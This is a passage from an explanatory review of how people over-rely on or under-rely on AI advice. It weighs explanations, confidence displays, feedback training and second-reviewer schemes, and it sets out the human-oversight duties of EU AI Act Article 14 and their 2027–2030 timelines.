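The claim rests instead on a statistical model of what participants said about the AI. Explanations made the AI seem somewhat more transparent. People who found it more transparent also tended to see it as more competent and more responsible for the outcome. Both beliefs were associated with a larger number of harmful switches. But among people who saw the AI as equally competent and equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have opposing effects on harmful switching.

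That is plausible, but the questionnaire came after the decisions, so people may have judged the AI competent because they had just followed its advice. In the model, perceived transparency also had almost the same total association with helpful switches (0.174) as with harmful ones (0.173), which looks more like a general readiness to accept advice than a specific weakness for bad advice. Participants found the task hard (5.8 out of 7 on average), but the stakes were low.

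Explanations do better when they make an error easy to see, as the highlighted maze routes in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues did.

### Displayed confidence

An AI can also report a confidence level for each answer. This takes little time to read and, unlike a general warning, tells people which advice to doubt. Suppose an AI contradicts someone on 100 yes-or-no questions. It is right on 45 of the 50 questions where it reports high confidence and on 20 of the 50 where it reports low confidence. Someone who switches to the AI's answer only when its reported confidence is high makes 25 errors, compared with 35 for someone who always switches. But if the AI were right equally often at both confidence levels, switching only at high confidence would lead to 50 errors.

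The benefit therefore depends on how informative the confidence scores are and whether people use them. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence relied on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what a remedy for both errors should achieve. Explanations changed little in the same study. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Tschandl and co-authors (2020) in which displayed confidence improved medical diagnoses. But in its own question-answering experiment, confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched, and its effect depended on the quality of the explanation.

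*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) notes that other results are also mixed. In the meal experiment, a message that appeared when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. Highlighting uncertain words had the least effect of the three changes Bo and colleagues tested, and it worsened people's opinion of the advice. A highlighted word reflects the model's uncertainty about which word to write next, not necessarily about the answer.

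People may need practice to interpret an AI's confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI's answer was right from its confidence alone. They learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low, and even for an AI that was less accurate when it was more confident. This is good evidence that people can learn what a score means. But the participants had no answers of their own to defend, and nothing important depended on their predictions.

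### Practice with feedback

Feedback can teach people about their own ability as well as the AI's, which the short tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* aimed to do. Participants who had overestimated their scores seemed to improve on both errors. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share who switched rose from 24% to 36%. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share who kept their answer rose from 29% to 52%.

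This result would be ideal on its own, but participants who had underestimated their scores got worse on both measures, falling from 68% to 45% and from 72% to 30%. As explained earlier, luck in the first set of questions could produce both changes, and the tutorial had no significant effect overall.

The best evidence that both errors can fall together comes from Shaw and Nave's bat-and-ball problems, where feedback combined with pay for correct answers raised d′ from about 0.3 to 1.2. Participants also got better at solving the problems themselves, so similar feedback might help much less on tasks that people can't learn to solve in a few minutes.

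Training can also focus on where an AI fails. *Knowing About Knowing* cites a study by Chiang and co-authors in which a brief lesson explained that a model may perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. People then over-relied on it less in those cases. Such a lesson is more useful than a general warning because it gives people a reason to keep trusting the model on familiar cases. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from military education, but the cadets' skill could also explain them.

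Feedback takes time, and some professionals, such as judges who jail defendants before trial, may never get it. An employer could instead have staff practise on old cases with known outcomes, provided the AI makes the same kinds of error on them as on new cases.

Some other remedies reduce only one of the two errors. Letting people adjust a forecast makes them more willing to use a good algorithm, but doesn't show them when the algorithm is wrong. Paying people for independent decisions reduces their acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice.

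### Asking a second person

An organisation can withhold the AI's advice from people rather than try to improve how they respond to it. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

The researchers simulated this by recombining answers from the ten datasets. In every dataset, the method was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. It takes extra work, since the second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

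The improvement came mostly from siding with the AI more often. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.5, barely higher than for people who received advice. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. By these averages, always siding with the AI would have led to about as few errors as this method, but no person would have approved the AI's answer in a disagreement.

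Choosing a skilled second person helps much more. When one of the most accurate people broke the tie, the least accurate third of participants did 17 points better than they did with AI advice. A hospital could apply this by asking senior doctors to decide only the cases on which a junior doctor and the AI disagree. Unlike the people in the simulation, though, the senior doctors would know that these cases were disputed.

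### What the EU AI Act requires

European law treats automation bias as a problem of awareness. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in its amended form, covers high-risk AI systems. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people who oversee them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias;
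- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- intervene or stop it.

The article never mentions under-reliance. Understanding a system's limits and interpreting its output correctly could reduce both errors, because they help people judge particular recommendations. Awareness of automation bias is more like a general warning. The article also protects an overseer's power to override the system, but it does not require anyone to check whether overrides improve decisions. A court could satisfy these requirements even if its judges mostly made worse decisions when they overruled a risk score, as judges did in the American study by Angelova and colleagues.

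This emphasis is partly justified, since the article's purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But rejecting correct advice can also endanger health, for example when a doctor dismisses an AI's accurate warning of cancer.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for placing the duty mainly on providers, which leaves out causes in a system's design and context of use. The paper also notes that a requirement of awareness is hard to enforce. An inspector can more easily check that the instructions mention automation bias than whether a tired official has it in mind.

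The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two people like Cara checked each match independently, both would accept 81% of right matches and only 9% of wrong ones, compared with 90% and 30% for one of them alone. The rule would therefore prevent many false identifications but cause more correct ones to be missed. Its benefit also depends on the two people working independently, and pairs in the simulated flights made about as many errors as individuals. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

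As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules. It also softened a separate duty on staff training. Companies must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it. High-risk systems in use before the starting date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
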